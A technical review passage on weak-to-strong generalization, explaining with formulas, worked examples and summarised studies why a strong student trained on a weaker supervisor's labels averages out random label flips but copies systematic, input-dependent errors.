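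Imitable errors often come from features the supervisor lacks. Wu and colleagues consider a weak model that has learned its task as well as its features allow, so its only error is the part of the truth those features miss. If the student has some of the missing features, training on weak labels teaches it not to use them. Wu and colleagues prove that this problem remains even with infinite data. In the film example, suppose the large model has a feature for negation and the small model does not. The large model could classify "not bad at all" correctly, but training on the weak labels teaches it to ignore the "not".

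Filtering out $Qe$ takes data as well. In Sudjianto and Burakov's Gaussian setting, if a student with $r$ features can represent the truth, its error after $n$ weak labels is

$$\|Pe\|^2 + \frac{r\,\|Qe\|^2}{n-r-1}.$$

This is the earlier formula with $\|Qe\|^2$ in place of $\tau^2$. A mistake that the student can't express affects it exactly as random noise of the same size would, even though the weak model would repeat that mistake every time. Whether a wrong label acts as random noise therefore depends partly on the student. With 100 features, $\|Pe\|^2=0.2$ and $\|Qe\|^2=1$, the student's error is again 0.3 after 1,101 labels and 0.21 after 10,101.

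### Predicting the gain from disagreement

Both $Pe$ and $Qe$ depend on the true function, which is unknown in real weak supervision. But the student's disagreement with its supervisor is easy to measure, and under one assumption it equals the gain.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this disagreement the misfit. In the notation above it is $\|f - Pf\|^2$, the average squared difference between the supervisor's answers and the student's. Since $f = f^* + e$, the misfit equals $\|Qf^* + Qe\|^2$. If the student can represent the truth, $Qf^*$ is zero and $A=0$, so

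$$\text{misfit} = \|Qe\|^2 = \text{gain}.$$

The original theorem is slightly more general, because the student can choose from any convex set of functions, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. The gain is then at least the misfit. If the set is all weighted sums of some features, the gain equals the misfit, which is Li and Cai's formula with $A=0$. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a misfit of zero and gains nothing.

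Charikar and colleagues tested the relation with networks in which they trained only the last linear layer. The weak features came from a two-layer network and the strong ones from an eight-layer network. Over 100 synthetic tasks, gain and misfit were almost equal. When they swapped the networks so that the better one supervised, the plot was mirrored, and the student lost more accuracy the more it disagreed with the supervisor. This follows from the decomposition, because if the supervisor makes almost no errors, $e$ is close to zero, so the misfit is about $A$ and the gain is about $-A$.

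A student's disagreement with its supervisor therefore doesn't by itself show that the student has improved, because it may come from the student's own limits. When $A$ is above zero, the misfit overstates the gain, by $2A$ if the part of the truth that the student misses is uncorrelated with the part of the error it filters out. This may have happened in some of the experiments on predicting chemical properties. Charikar and colleagues estimated each student's error as the supervisor's error minus the misfit. On one dataset, ESOL, the estimate for one student was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, while its actual error was 1.39. The estimates were more useful for ranking. On two of the three datasets, the student with the lowest estimate also had the lowest true error.

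The theorem does not distinguish random from systematic errors, and Charikar and colleagues remark that in their setting any misfit is "in the correct direction". The kind of error still matters because it determines how large the misfit will be, but applying the theorem requires knowing only the misfit, not which kind of error produced it.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the relation to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Their result still needs a convex set. For sets that aren't convex, they use weighted averages of $k$ strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as $k$ grows.

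*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) objects that proofs of this kind often assume the student can represent the truth, and so don't explain why improvement usually requires a larger student. Suppose two students can both represent the truth, and one can represent everything the other can and more. By the decomposition, the more flexible student has at least as much imitable error, so it gains no more than the other and usually less. Yet in Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer errors. An explanation has to involve which features the larger model has and which it learns from first, as well as how many functions it can represent.

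### Random flips and model errors in the same formulas

Both kinds of wrong label fit this framework if we code the two classes as $+1$ and $-1$. A wrong label then differs from the truth by 2, so its squared error is 4. If 30% of the labels are wrong, their mean squared error over the whole set is $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$, whether the errors are random or come from a weak model.

Random flips at rate $\rho$ multiply the signal by $1-2\rho$, so the average label is $(1-2\rho)f^*(x)$. At $\rho=0.3$, that is $0.4f^*(x)$. The flips therefore introduce a systematic error of $-0.6f^*$, which contributes $0.6^2 = 0.36$ to the labels' squared error. The remaining 0.84 is noise that averages out. With unlimited labels, the student learns $0.4\,Pf^*$, while the ceiling model learns $Pf^*$. The student's outputs are 60% smaller than the ceiling model's but have the same sign, so the two models classify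 every input the same way. If the student can represent the truth, PGR is 1 measured by accuracy and only 0.7 measured by squared error.

A fixed weak model instead outputs $-f^*(x)$ on one region of inputs and $f^*(x)$ everywhere else. If the region contains 30% of the inputs, the squared error is again 1.2, but all of it is systematic, and a student that can represent the region reproduces the full error.

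If the student can represent the region only roughly, the result depends on which other inputs its features group with that region. Suppose the weak model mislabels 300 of 1,000 film reviews. Suppose also that the student's features encode each review's true sentiment and one other property, and that the student gives the same answer to all reviews that match on both.

In one case the other property is whether the review contains a negation. All 300 errors fall among the 400 reviews with negations, in the same proportion for positive and negative ones. The student can't tell these 300 reviews from the 100 that the weak model labeled correctly, so on all 400 it learns the average label, which is $(100-300)/400 = -0.5$ times the truth. It therefore gets all 400 wrong, and its accuracy is 60%, below the supervisor's 70%.

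In the other case, the property is length, and the 300 errors fall among 750 long reviews. The average label for these long reviews is $(450-300)/750 = 0.2$ times the true label. This average has the correct sign, so the student classifies every review correctly.

The supervisor's squared error is 1.2, and the student's is lower in both cases, at 0.9 with negations and 0.48 with length. So a student can improve in squared error, the measure the theorems use, and still lose accuracy.

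### Limits of the formulas

The exact formulas, like Li and Cai's example, require squared loss and a student whose predictions are linear in its training labels. The training settings must also not depend on the labels, so an experimenter can't use the weak labels to choose the stopping time or the amount of regularization. Sudjianto and Burakov exclude even fine-tuning with adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model) because it changes the student's features. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic.

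The split into copied and filtered error also holds only if the student finds the best possible fit. Many training methods instead shrink the student's outputs towards zero, and the supervisor's error can then cancel some of the shrinkage. Li and Cai give an example in which the true answer is 1 and the training method always halves the label it gets. Trained on the correct label, the student outputs 0.5 and has a squared error of 0.25. Trained on a weak label of 2, it outputs 1 and has no error, so it does better than with the correct label. The supervisor's squared error is 1, so PGR is $1/0.75$, or about 1.33.

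### Why students copy less than they could

A student may fail to learn an error it could represent, for example because training ends too early. Gradient descent on a linear model learns quickly along the directions in which the features vary most and slowly along the rest. Wu and colleagues show that a student copies its supervisor's error one for one in the directions it has learned, and only a small fraction of it in the others. If the truth lies mostly in the high-variance directions and the error is spread over the low-variance ones, a student that stops at the right moment has learned most of the truth and little of the error. Their proof that the student improves assumes that neither model has blind spots, so the error the student removes is noise from the supervisor's own training.

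Early stopping can also remove error that doesn't come from noise. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks with random features, where wider networks are stronger. The supervisor has the best weights its width allows, so its error comes from having too few features. For one class of target functions, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error to a tenth reduces the student's to a hundredth. With other stopping times or targets, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

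A student may also have too few labels to determine its supervisor's function. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that this alone can let the student beat its supervisor, even if the two models have the same features, use the same training rule and train until they fit their labels exactly. If there are fewer labels than features, many sets of weights fit equally well, and the student takes the smallest, which can't fully reproduce the supervisor. The student can beat its supervisor when it has enough labels to learn most of the true function but not so many that it also learns the supervisor's noise. For some noise levels, this happens in two separate ranges of label counts but not between them.

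This is nearly the opposite of what happens with random flips, where every extra label helps. Zeinalpour and Najafi read *Distillation Scaling Laws* as evidence of the same pattern in language models, because it reports that the student loses its advantage when it trains on too many teacher-labelled examples.

Finally, optimisation may fail to find a student that copies the teacher, even when one exists. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students often gave very different predictions from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. Some failed to match the teacher even on their training data, which suggests that the cause was optimisation rather than too few examples. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the researchers added artificially generated images to the training set. As they added more,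 the student agreed with its teacher more often, but the student's accuracy on real test images fell.

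## Experiments that hold accuracy fixed and change only the errors

A student may copy less of its supervisor's error than its features allow, so only experiments can show how much it copies. Burns and colleagues ran the first such experiments in 2023, in an appendix to their original paper on weak-to-strong generalization. They trained students on sets of weak labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different examples. The experiments were small and used models from the GPT-4 family, which newer models have since surpassed.

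### A supervisor the student can imitate exactly

The simplest experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions with proposed answers that a classifier has to mark as right or wrong. Burns and colleagues ran each item through a mid-sized language model and used the model's activations as $d$ features. They then trained linear probes (here logistic regressions) on these frozen features. The weak supervisor, $M_k$, was a probe that could use only the first $k$ features. It trained on 10,000 correctly labelled examples and then gave hard labels to 13,000 others. The student trained on those labels and could use all $d$ features.

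In this design, the student can imitate every error the supervisor makes. The supervisor decides by a weighted sum of $k$ features, and the student can compute the same sum by giving the other $d-k$ features a weight of zero.

When trained on the supervisor's own labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The two agreed on far more test examples than the supervisor got right, so the student had also learned many of the supervisor's errors. Agreement was below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attributed to limited data and light regularization.

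They then randomly flipped some of the correct labels for the same task until the labels' accuracy matched the weak probe's. The student trained on these labels became substantially more accurate than the labels were.

They also mixed the two kinds of error by randomly flipping varying shares of the labels from $M_{300}$, the probe with 300 features. The student's accuracy was close to that of $M_{300}$ itself. This matches the prediction of the error formulas in the previous section that the student averages out the flips and keeps the systematic errors.

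PGR can also make a student trained on the mixture look better than it is. Suppose $M_{300}$ is 80% accurate and the experimenter flips 20% of its labels. The labels are then $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$ accurate. If the ceiling is 90% and the student gets back to 80% only by reproducing $M_{300}$'s original labels, its PGR is still $12/22$, or about 0.55.

In a separate but similar experiment, Burns and colleagues added random noise to a real weak model's labels, which left the model's systematic errors in place. The students matched the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

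By the squared rule from earlier, 13,000 labels with 30% flipped are worth roughly 2,080 clean ones, and 13,000 with 40% flipped are worth only about 520. Random flips should therefore lose some of their advantage when the labels are very poor.

The near-zero gain on SciQ may also be specific to these features, data and training rule, since students in earlier results copied less than they could. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) looks for a simple theoretical setting in which weak-to-strong generalization provably has different phases. It does this through benign overfitting, in which a model fits imperfect training labels exactly and still does well on new inputs.

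### Six sets of labels with one error rate

Burns and colleagues compared a real weak model with five artificial supervisors on their language datasets. To make each artificial supervisor, they took the correct labels and flipped as many as the weak model had got wrong, choosing different examples each time.

| Label set | Examples with wrong labels | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those the small model gets wrong | Real weak-model errors |
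| Random | A random selection | Pure noise |
| Longest prompt | The longest, counted in characters | A bias that is easy to learn |
| Shortest prompt | The shortest | A bias that is easy to learn |
| Ceiling model unsure | Those on which the ceiling model is least confident | Probably a bias that is hard to learn |
| Ceiling model confidently right | Those the ceiling model gets right with most confidence | Probably an adversarial bias |

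Burns and colleagues say they wanted pure noise, easy and hard biases, and an adversarial bias, but they don't assign every label set to one of these. Entries marked "probably" are the most likely reading.

They found that generalization "can vary wildly" between the sets. They name random noise as an error structure that generalizes well, and report that students learn errors based on prompt length much faster than they learn a weak model's errors. They do not rank all six sets in the text.

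A ranking might not mean much, because it would depend on the student. Li and Cai prove a strong version of this for the least-squares students described earlier. If the ceiling model's error is $A$ and the supervisor's is $E$, the student's error lies between $A$ and $A+E$ inclusive, and every value in that range occurs for some set of supervisor errors. If $A=0$, supervisors with the same squared error can therefore produce any PGR from 0 to 1.

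A small made-up example shows how the two sets based on the ceiling model's confidence can have opposite effects. Suppose each input has a score $z$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The true label is the sign of $z$, and the ceiling model is more confident the further $z$ is from zero. A simple student predicts $bz$ and chooses the weight $b$ by least squares, which gives $b = 3\,E[\tilde y z]$, where $E$ now stands for the average over inputs. If 30% of the labels are wrong, there are three cases:

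- With random flips, $E[\tilde y z] = 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ and $b=0.6$. The sign is right, so the student classifies every input correctly.
- With errors on the least confident inputs, where $z$ is between −0.3 and 0.3, $E[\tilde y z] = 0.455-0.045 = 0.41$ and $b=1.23$. The student is again right everywhere.
- With errors on the most confident inputs, where $z$ is above 0.7 or below −0.7, $E[\tilde y z] = 0.245-0.255=-0.01$ and $b=-0.03$. The sign is now wrong, and so is every answer.

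A more flexible student could learn to reverse its answer at 0.3 or 0.7. It would then copy both systematic label sets perfectly and stay at 70% accuracy on them, but it would still average out the random flips. Errors on uncertain inputs therefore harm only the flexible student, which reproduces all of them.

### Writing the weak label into the prompt

Burns and colleagues also tested the case where the weak model's labels are trivial to copy. They added each label to its prompt, with wording such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could match its supervisor by repeating a word from the prompt.

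Average PGR fell to $0.002 \pm 0.003$, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. The confidence loss, which rewards a student for confidence in its own predictions, did only slightly better on average.

This experiment isolates imitation better than the six label sets do, because changing the errors in those sets also changed the labels, along with anything else about them that affects training. In this experiment, the weak labels stay the same, including their mistakes, and only the input changes. The student is also the same pretrained model and still has whatever knowledge of the task let it beat its supervisor on the original prompts, but it stops using that knowledge once a simpler rule fits the labels.

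The test is extreme, since a real weak model's answer never appears in the input. It shows what happens in that extreme case but gives little evidence of how close an ordinary weak-to-strong test comes to it.

### How many errors a student copies

Burns and colleagues measured student–supervisor agreement, the share of test examples on which the student and the weak supervisor give the same answer. On a two-choice task, agreement and the two models' accuracies together determine how many of the supervisor's errors the student repeats.

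Let $w$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $s$ the student's accuracy and $a$ their agreement. Let $c$ be the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student also gives, and $m$ the share of its errors that the student repeats. Then

$$a = wc + (1-w)m, \qquad s = wc + (1-w)(1-m).$$

Subtracting one from the other and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac12 + \frac{a-s}{2(1-w)}.$$

If the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student is 74% accurate and they agree on 90% of examples, then $m = 0.5 + 0.16/0.6$, so the student repeats about 77% of the supervisor's errors. The formula also implies that the student repeats more than half of the supervisor's errors exactly when their agreement is higher than the student's accuracy.

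A perfect student would agree with its supervisor only where the supervisor is right, so its agreement rate $a$ would equal the supervisor's accuracy $w$. Burns and colleagues found that agreement after ordinary fine-tuning was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so their students were clearly copying some errors. This held for language tasks, chess puzzles and predicting chatbot preferences, and for all model sizes.

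Agreement between a student and its supervisor is hard to interpret without knowing the supervisor's accuracy. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that agreement under ordinary fine-tuning stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 across student sizes, and interprets this as a sign of mimicry. If the supervisor were 70% accurate, an agreement of 0.90 would mean that the student repeats at least two thirds of the supervisor's errors, but if the supervisor were 90% accurate, a student that made no mistakes would have the same agreement.

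### Larger students copy fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with a given supervisor in all three kinds of task. They had expected larger students, which have more capacity and trained on the same objective, to be better imitators. On the language tasks, agreement fell especially steeply on the examples that the supervisor got wrong. The fall also appeared when the researchers measured the student's loss on the weak labels instead of its accuracy.

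They suggest that pretrained models struggle to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when there isn't much fine-tuning data. This is consistent with the finding from distillation research, described earlier, that students often fail to match their teachers even when they have the capacity.

But larger students are also more capable, and this alone would lower their agreement with wrong labels. Suppose a supervisor gets 300 questions wrong. A small model trained on correct labels would get 100 of them right, and a large model would get 200. Suppose also that both models, when trained on weak labels, copy the supervisor on a random half of the 300 and answer the rest as they would have after training on correct labels. The small student repeats 150 errors by copying and makes another 100 of its own, so it gets 83% of the 300 wrong. The large student repeats 150 and makes another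 50, so it gets 67% wrong. The large student therefore seems to copy less, even though both copy equally often.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison with the ceiling model's answers, which the earlier argument over Burns and colleagues' graphs lacked. Goel and colleagues used newer open models, pairing four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 of the original language tasks.

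On average, the supervisors were 79.2% accurate, the trained students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%. Either the supervisor or the ceiling model, or both, gave the right answer on an average of 89.2% of questions. The supervisors were therefore wrong on 20.8% of questions, and the ceiling models got just under half of those right. Both models were wrong on the rest, about 10.8% of all questions. A student that gives the supervisor's answer to one of these may be making a mistake it would have made anyway.

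When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the students were right 71.9% of the time, so they repeated about 28% of the errors they should have been able to avoid. Goel and colleagues trained the students with the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues found reduces copying. With ordinary fine-tuning, the students would probably have repeated a larger share of these errors.

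Copying the supervisor also helped on some questions. The students were right on 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. They had apparently learned things from the supervisor that the same base model didn't learn from correct labels. A method that stopped all imitation would also lose these correct answers.

Goel and colleagues also asked whether overlap in errors before training predicts how much a student will gain. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to correct for accuracy. For hard answers to two-choice questions, their measure comes down to

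$$\kappa = \frac{a_0-a_{\text{chance}}}{1-a_{\text{chance}}}, \qquad a_{\text{chance}} = w s_0 + (1-w)(1-s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the student's accuracy before training and $a_0$ is its agreement with the supervisor at that point. If $w=0.7$ and $s_0=0.75$, two models with unrelated errors would agree on 60% of questions. Actual agreement of 80% gives $\kappa=0.5$.

The more similar the two models' errors were, the less the student improved on its own starting accuracy, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the models reduced the correlation to −0.35, so much of it reflected that difference. Goel and colleagues point out that a causal test would have to change how similar two models are without making either less capable. The experiments on SciQ and on prompts containing the weak label instead directly change how easily the student can predict the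 errors.

### Between random flips and a label in the prompt

Real weak-model errors lie between the extremes because they are predictable in principle but hard to learn in a short fine-tuning run. A larger model does not already have a feature for "questions that a smaller model gets wrong", so it has to build one from the labels, and it learns the simpler parts of the pattern first.

The research group EleutherAI describes this in terms of prior belief. The labels are better evidence for the weak model's rules of thumb than for the true answers, since those rules fit every label. But pretraining gives the student a strong prior in favour of the true answers. On this view, whether the student ends up closer to the weak model's rules or to the true answers depends on how much data it sees and how natural those rules are to it.

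### What equal accuracy leaves unequal

Even when the error rate is matched across the six label sets, at least three other properties that affect training can vary along with the errors: class balance, difficulty and confidence.

Burns and colleagues balanced the true classes, but a weak model can still predict one class more often. In a set of 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, flipping 300 labels at random leaves about 500 labels positive. A weak model with the same accuracy might mislabel 100 positive reviews and 200 negative ones, which makes 600 labels positive. A student trained on those labels may then lean towards "positive", as it would under class-conditional noise. The length-based sets have the same problem if longer examples more often belong to one class. An experimenter could isolate the effect of content by flipping labels at random within each class, at the weak model's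 error rate for that class, but none of the six sets was made this way.

Random flips and weak-model errors also differ in how they affect hard examples. Random flips leave 70% of the hard examples correctly labelled, while a weak model may get most of them wrong, so its student trains on more wrong labels for hard examples and fewer correct ones. The shortage of correct labels matters even when no labels are wrong, as Burns and colleagues showed in a separate experiment. They rated an example's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably got it right, then trained students on correctly labelled examples up to some level of difficulty, keeping the number of examples fixed. Students generally did better on the full test set when the training data included harder examples, although small students got worse again once the examples were too hard for them.

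In chess, models trained only on easy puzzles with correct answers improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Part of the harm from a weak model's labels may therefore come from the lack of correct labels on hard examples. Retraining the student without the mislabelled examples would show how large that part is.

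Even the length-based sets may not be neutral in difficulty. When Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the difficulty of questions, it tended to rate longer ones as harder. They suspected that some of these were easier for small models because the extra text gave more context.

The two sets of labels probably differ in confidence too, because the weak model's labels were soft, as in the other language tests, and the flipped labels were presumably hard. This difference could affect the comparison in either direction. Burns and colleagues found their weak models well calibrated, so many of the wrong labels would have been close to 50% and done little damage. But exact probabilities carry more information about the weak model's function than yes-or-no labels do, which could make that function easier for the strong model to copy. The SciQ experiment avoids this problem because its weak probe gave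 hard labels.

These gaps weaken any claim about how much of the difference in PGR comes from imitable errors, but they don't undermine the basic result. On SciQ, label format can't explain the difference, and the test with the verdict in the prompt keeps the balance, difficulty and confidence of the labels the same.

### Newer models

EleutherAI repeated the basic test with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where the models left room for improvement. On four others, every model scored almost perfectly. EleutherAI calculated PGR from how well the models ranked examples, not from their accuracy. The Anthropic experiments described earlier also used a small Qwen model as the supervisor. These results confirm that students can gain from labels with real weak-model errors, but neither set of experiments compares those labels with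 randomly flipped labels of equal accuracy.

EleutherAI's results are also a reason for caution about the SciQ experiment, because they suggest that the size of an effect in linear probes may not predict its size in fine-tuned models. Burns and colleagues had found similar trends in linear probes and full fine-tuning. In EleutherAI's tests, however, linear probes on Llama's activations did poorly on many datasets, though they occasionally beat the fine-tuned student.

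In a matched comparison on Llama models, by contrast, random flips did worse. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had each model label a dataset by searching for labels that it found consistent and mutually predictable. They made a second set with the same accuracy by corrupting correct labels at random. They then put labelled examples into the model's prompt and asked it to label new ones. The model's own labels always gave substantially better results. Wen and colleagues suspect that these labels fit the model's understanding of the task more closely.

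The small number of examples in a prompt helps explain the reversal. In the task of comparing chatbot replies, a prompt holds about 160. If 30% of those labels are random errors, then by the squared rule all 160 are only about as useful as 26 clean ones. The rule describes training and may not carry over exactly to prompting, but noise should still do a lot of harm with so few examples.

The supervisor and the student were also the same model, so the student would have made most of the supervisor's errors anyway, and copying them lowered its accuracy only slightly. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a model fine-tuned on its own labels reached 90.9%, against 92.0% with correct labels. In an ordinary weak-to-strong test, a student trained on correct labels would be much more accurate than its supervisor, so it loses accuracy by copying the supervisor's errors. When there is such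 a gap and enough data to average out random flips, the flips are easier to learn from than the weak model's real errors.

### The warning about human errors

Discussing their own comparison, Burns and colleagues say it is trivial to pick errors that generalize well, such as random noise. They add that such errors are very unlike human errors, which are the ones that matter for supervising superhuman models. They also describe the errors in their weak labels as much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

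*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) gives a reason to expect that people's errors would also be of the harder kind. Errors in unreliable human supervision tend to be systematic because they come from failures of reasoning or social biases.

Human errors may also be easier for a model to imitate than another model's errors. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, but the students in the 2023 experiments weren't trained to predict GPT-2-sized models. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their tests with real weak models may be too optimistic. Larger students copied their supervisors' errors less in those tests, but if this was because small models' errors are unfamiliar, it may not happen with human supervisors. A more capable student could be better at predicting its raters' mistakes.

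Some newer evidence suggests that models readily pick up on a person's stated opinion. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character to the prompt who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. They tested methods that use no labels for the task, or only labels from a much easier one. Performance dropped, even though nothing in training rewarded agreement with the character. In the earlier test with the verdict in the prompt, the weak labels did reward agreement, which gave the student an additional incentive to follow the verdict. Neither experiment used the judgments of real people.

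Supervision by other AI models might also become less favourable than it was in 2023. Goel and colleagues compared the answers of 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If a future supervisor and student make the same mistakes, the student will correct fewer of its supervisor's errors.

Burns and colleagues proposed having people with limited knowledge, such as third graders, label the training data for a strong model. Comparing that model with one trained on labels from an equally accurate small model would show whether human errors are easier to copy than the small model's.

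## Random and real errors compared in other training settings

Burns and colleagues did not control for class balance in their matched label sets. Researchers who study noisy labels control for it by measuring the real labels' transition matrix, which gives the rate at which each class is mislabeled as each other class, and drawing random errors at those rates. The two sets of labels then differ only in which examples are wrong.

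These studies test whether errors that depend on the input are worse than random ones when the labels come from people, rules or other models. None of them trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels, so most have no performance gap to recover.

### Human mistakes on small photographs

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to label the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and one labelled each CIFAR-100 image. The researchers made several sets of labels for CIFAR-10. One set uses the majority label, others use a single worker's label, and a "worst" set uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one.

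To see whether the mistakes depended on more than the class, they sorted the images of each class into five clusters of similar images, using features from a network trained on correct labels. They then counted how often the workers gave each wrong label within each cluster. Among pictures of deer, for example, the rates clearly differed from cluster to cluster. Random errors drawn from the same transition matrix gave nearly the same rates in all five. (The next section covers the formal test.)

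They also trained a standard image network, ResNet-34, on each set of labels. With correct labels, its test accuracy was 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100. The table shows how far accuracy fell below these figures with the other labels.

| Label set | Wrong labels | Points lost, human errors | Points lost, random errors with the same matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three | 9% | 5.2 | 0.8 |
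| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17% | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three | 40% | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40% | 21.2 | 20.0 |

On CIFAR-10, one worker's mistakes did about four times as much harm as random errors between the same classes. Yet these mistakes were much less repeatable than a fixed model's. Taking the majority label from three workers cut the error rate from about 18% to 9%, and all three gave the same wrong label for only about 0.5% of images. So an error can do more harm than a random flip even if another labeller would probably not repeat it.

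The difference nearly disappears on CIFAR-100, mainly because the random errors did so much damage there. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so the network probably had too few to average out even the random errors. Some of the human "errors" on CIFAR-100 were also arguably right. When a photograph shows a man holding a flatfish, the official label is usually "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man".

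### Six sources of error in one text task

Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, made a similar comparison for named entity recognition, in which a model marks the names in a text and classifies each as a person, organisation, location and so on. They took 5,885 sentences from news articles with carefully corrected labels and collected six imperfect labellings of the same sentences. For each imperfect labelling, they also made a simulated version with random errors drawn from its transition matrix.

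They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on every version and scored it by F1. F1 combines the share of true names the model finds with the share of names it marks that are correct. Training on the corrected labels gave an F1 of 94.0. "Wrong labels" in the table means 100 minus the F1 of the labels themselves.

| Source of the labels | Wrong labels, real | Wrong labels, simulated | Model's F1, real errors | Model's F1, simulated errors |
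|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (the dataset's original labels) | 5.5% | 5.9% | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| Crowd workers, using the correct label if anyone gave it | 15.3% | 17.9% | 86.7 | 88.9 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 41.3% | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| Matching against databases of names | 31.3% | 39.2% | 70.8 | 74.5 |
| Majority vote of 16 rules, name lists and models | 40.4% | 41.2% | 65.9 | 63.1 |
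| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 47.2% | 62.6 | 68.6 |

The model scored 2.5 points higher on average with simulated errors than with real ones, and the true difference is probably larger. Merdjanovska and colleagues matched the error rates word by word, but a name can span several words. When errors were counted by whole names, the simulated labels had a higher error rate than the real ones in all six cases, yet the model still scored higher with them in five. The researchers also tried uniform random errors, which were even easier for the model to handle.

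The difference between real and simulated errors is clearest with the expert labels. Only 5.5% of these labels were wrong, but the errors lowered the model's score by 4.2 points, while simulated errors at a similar rate lowered it by 0.3. About three quarters of the expert errors gave a correctly marked name the wrong type, which a model can learn to do if the experts did it consistently. When tested on names that had been mislabelled in training, the model was mostly right if the errors were simulated at this low rate, but mostly wrong if they were real.

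The three labellings that combine the answers of several workers or rules also have the smallest gaps, averaging 0.4 points, though six cases are too few to rely on. The gaps for the other three, GPT-3.5, the experts and the database matching, average 4.5 points. Combining labellers should make errors less regular, because an example's label then depends partly on which labellers happened to see it. Gu and colleagues' pool of models, described earlier, works in the same way. But this can't fully explain the result for the vote of 16 rules, where the real errors did less harm than the simulated ones.

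### What more data does to each kind of error

If a student can average out random errors but not errors that depend on the input, more data should help with the first kind and stop helping with the second. Algan and Ulusoy (2020), in *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They created artificial input-dependent errors by using a trained network to find images that looked like another class and giving those images that class's label.

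With 35% of the labels wrong, a small convolutional network reached these test accuracies:

| Share of the training images used | Uniform random errors | Class-conditional errors | Input-dependent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 62% | 66% |
| 10% | 82% | 76% | 77% |
| 40% | 88% | 86% | 75% |
| 100% | 89% | 89% | 76% |

Training on all the images instead of 10% of them did not improve the network's accuracy when the errors were input-dependent. If the ceiling is about 91%, the accuracy the network reached with only 5% of labels flipped, then PGR on the full data is 0.92 for uniform errors and 0.42 for input-dependent errors.

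The network was copying many of the input-dependent errors. Algan and Ulusoy also found that it agreed with 83% of the noisy labels on images it hadn't trained on. Only 65% of those labels were correct, so the network repeated the wrong label on at least 18% of the images, or about half of the errors. Under uniform errors, agreement was 58%, as expected from a network that is right 89% of the time and repeats none of the errors ($0.65 \times 0.89 \approx 0.58$).

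The class-conditional column shows that structured errors don't always do lasting harm. These errors mostly replaced the correct label with a similar class. They reduced accuracy more than uniform errors when there was little data, but the difference disappeared with all the data. This fits the earlier derivation, in which class-conditional errors do little lasting harm as long as the correct label stays the most common. At higher error rates, the correct label is no longer the most common. With 75% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 81% under uniform errors, 43% under input-dependent errors and 21% under class-conditional errors.

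In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) used far less data and found that class-conditional errors did a lot of harm. Their model, Laya, has about 395 million parameters. It reads a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. An LLM wrote and labelled the 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples, then screened them in a second pass.

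Khan and Misri injected two kinds of error. One replaced the correct label with a random wrong option. The other always replaced it with the same "partner", the wrong option that models trained on clean labels gave the highest probability. For example, a question about logging in might always get the label for password problems.

| Labels changed | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | |
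| 10%, random option | 86.7% | −0.2 |
| 20%, random option | 83.5% | −3.4 |
| 40%, random option | 78.1% | −8.7 |
| 20%, partner option | 79.4% | −7.4 |

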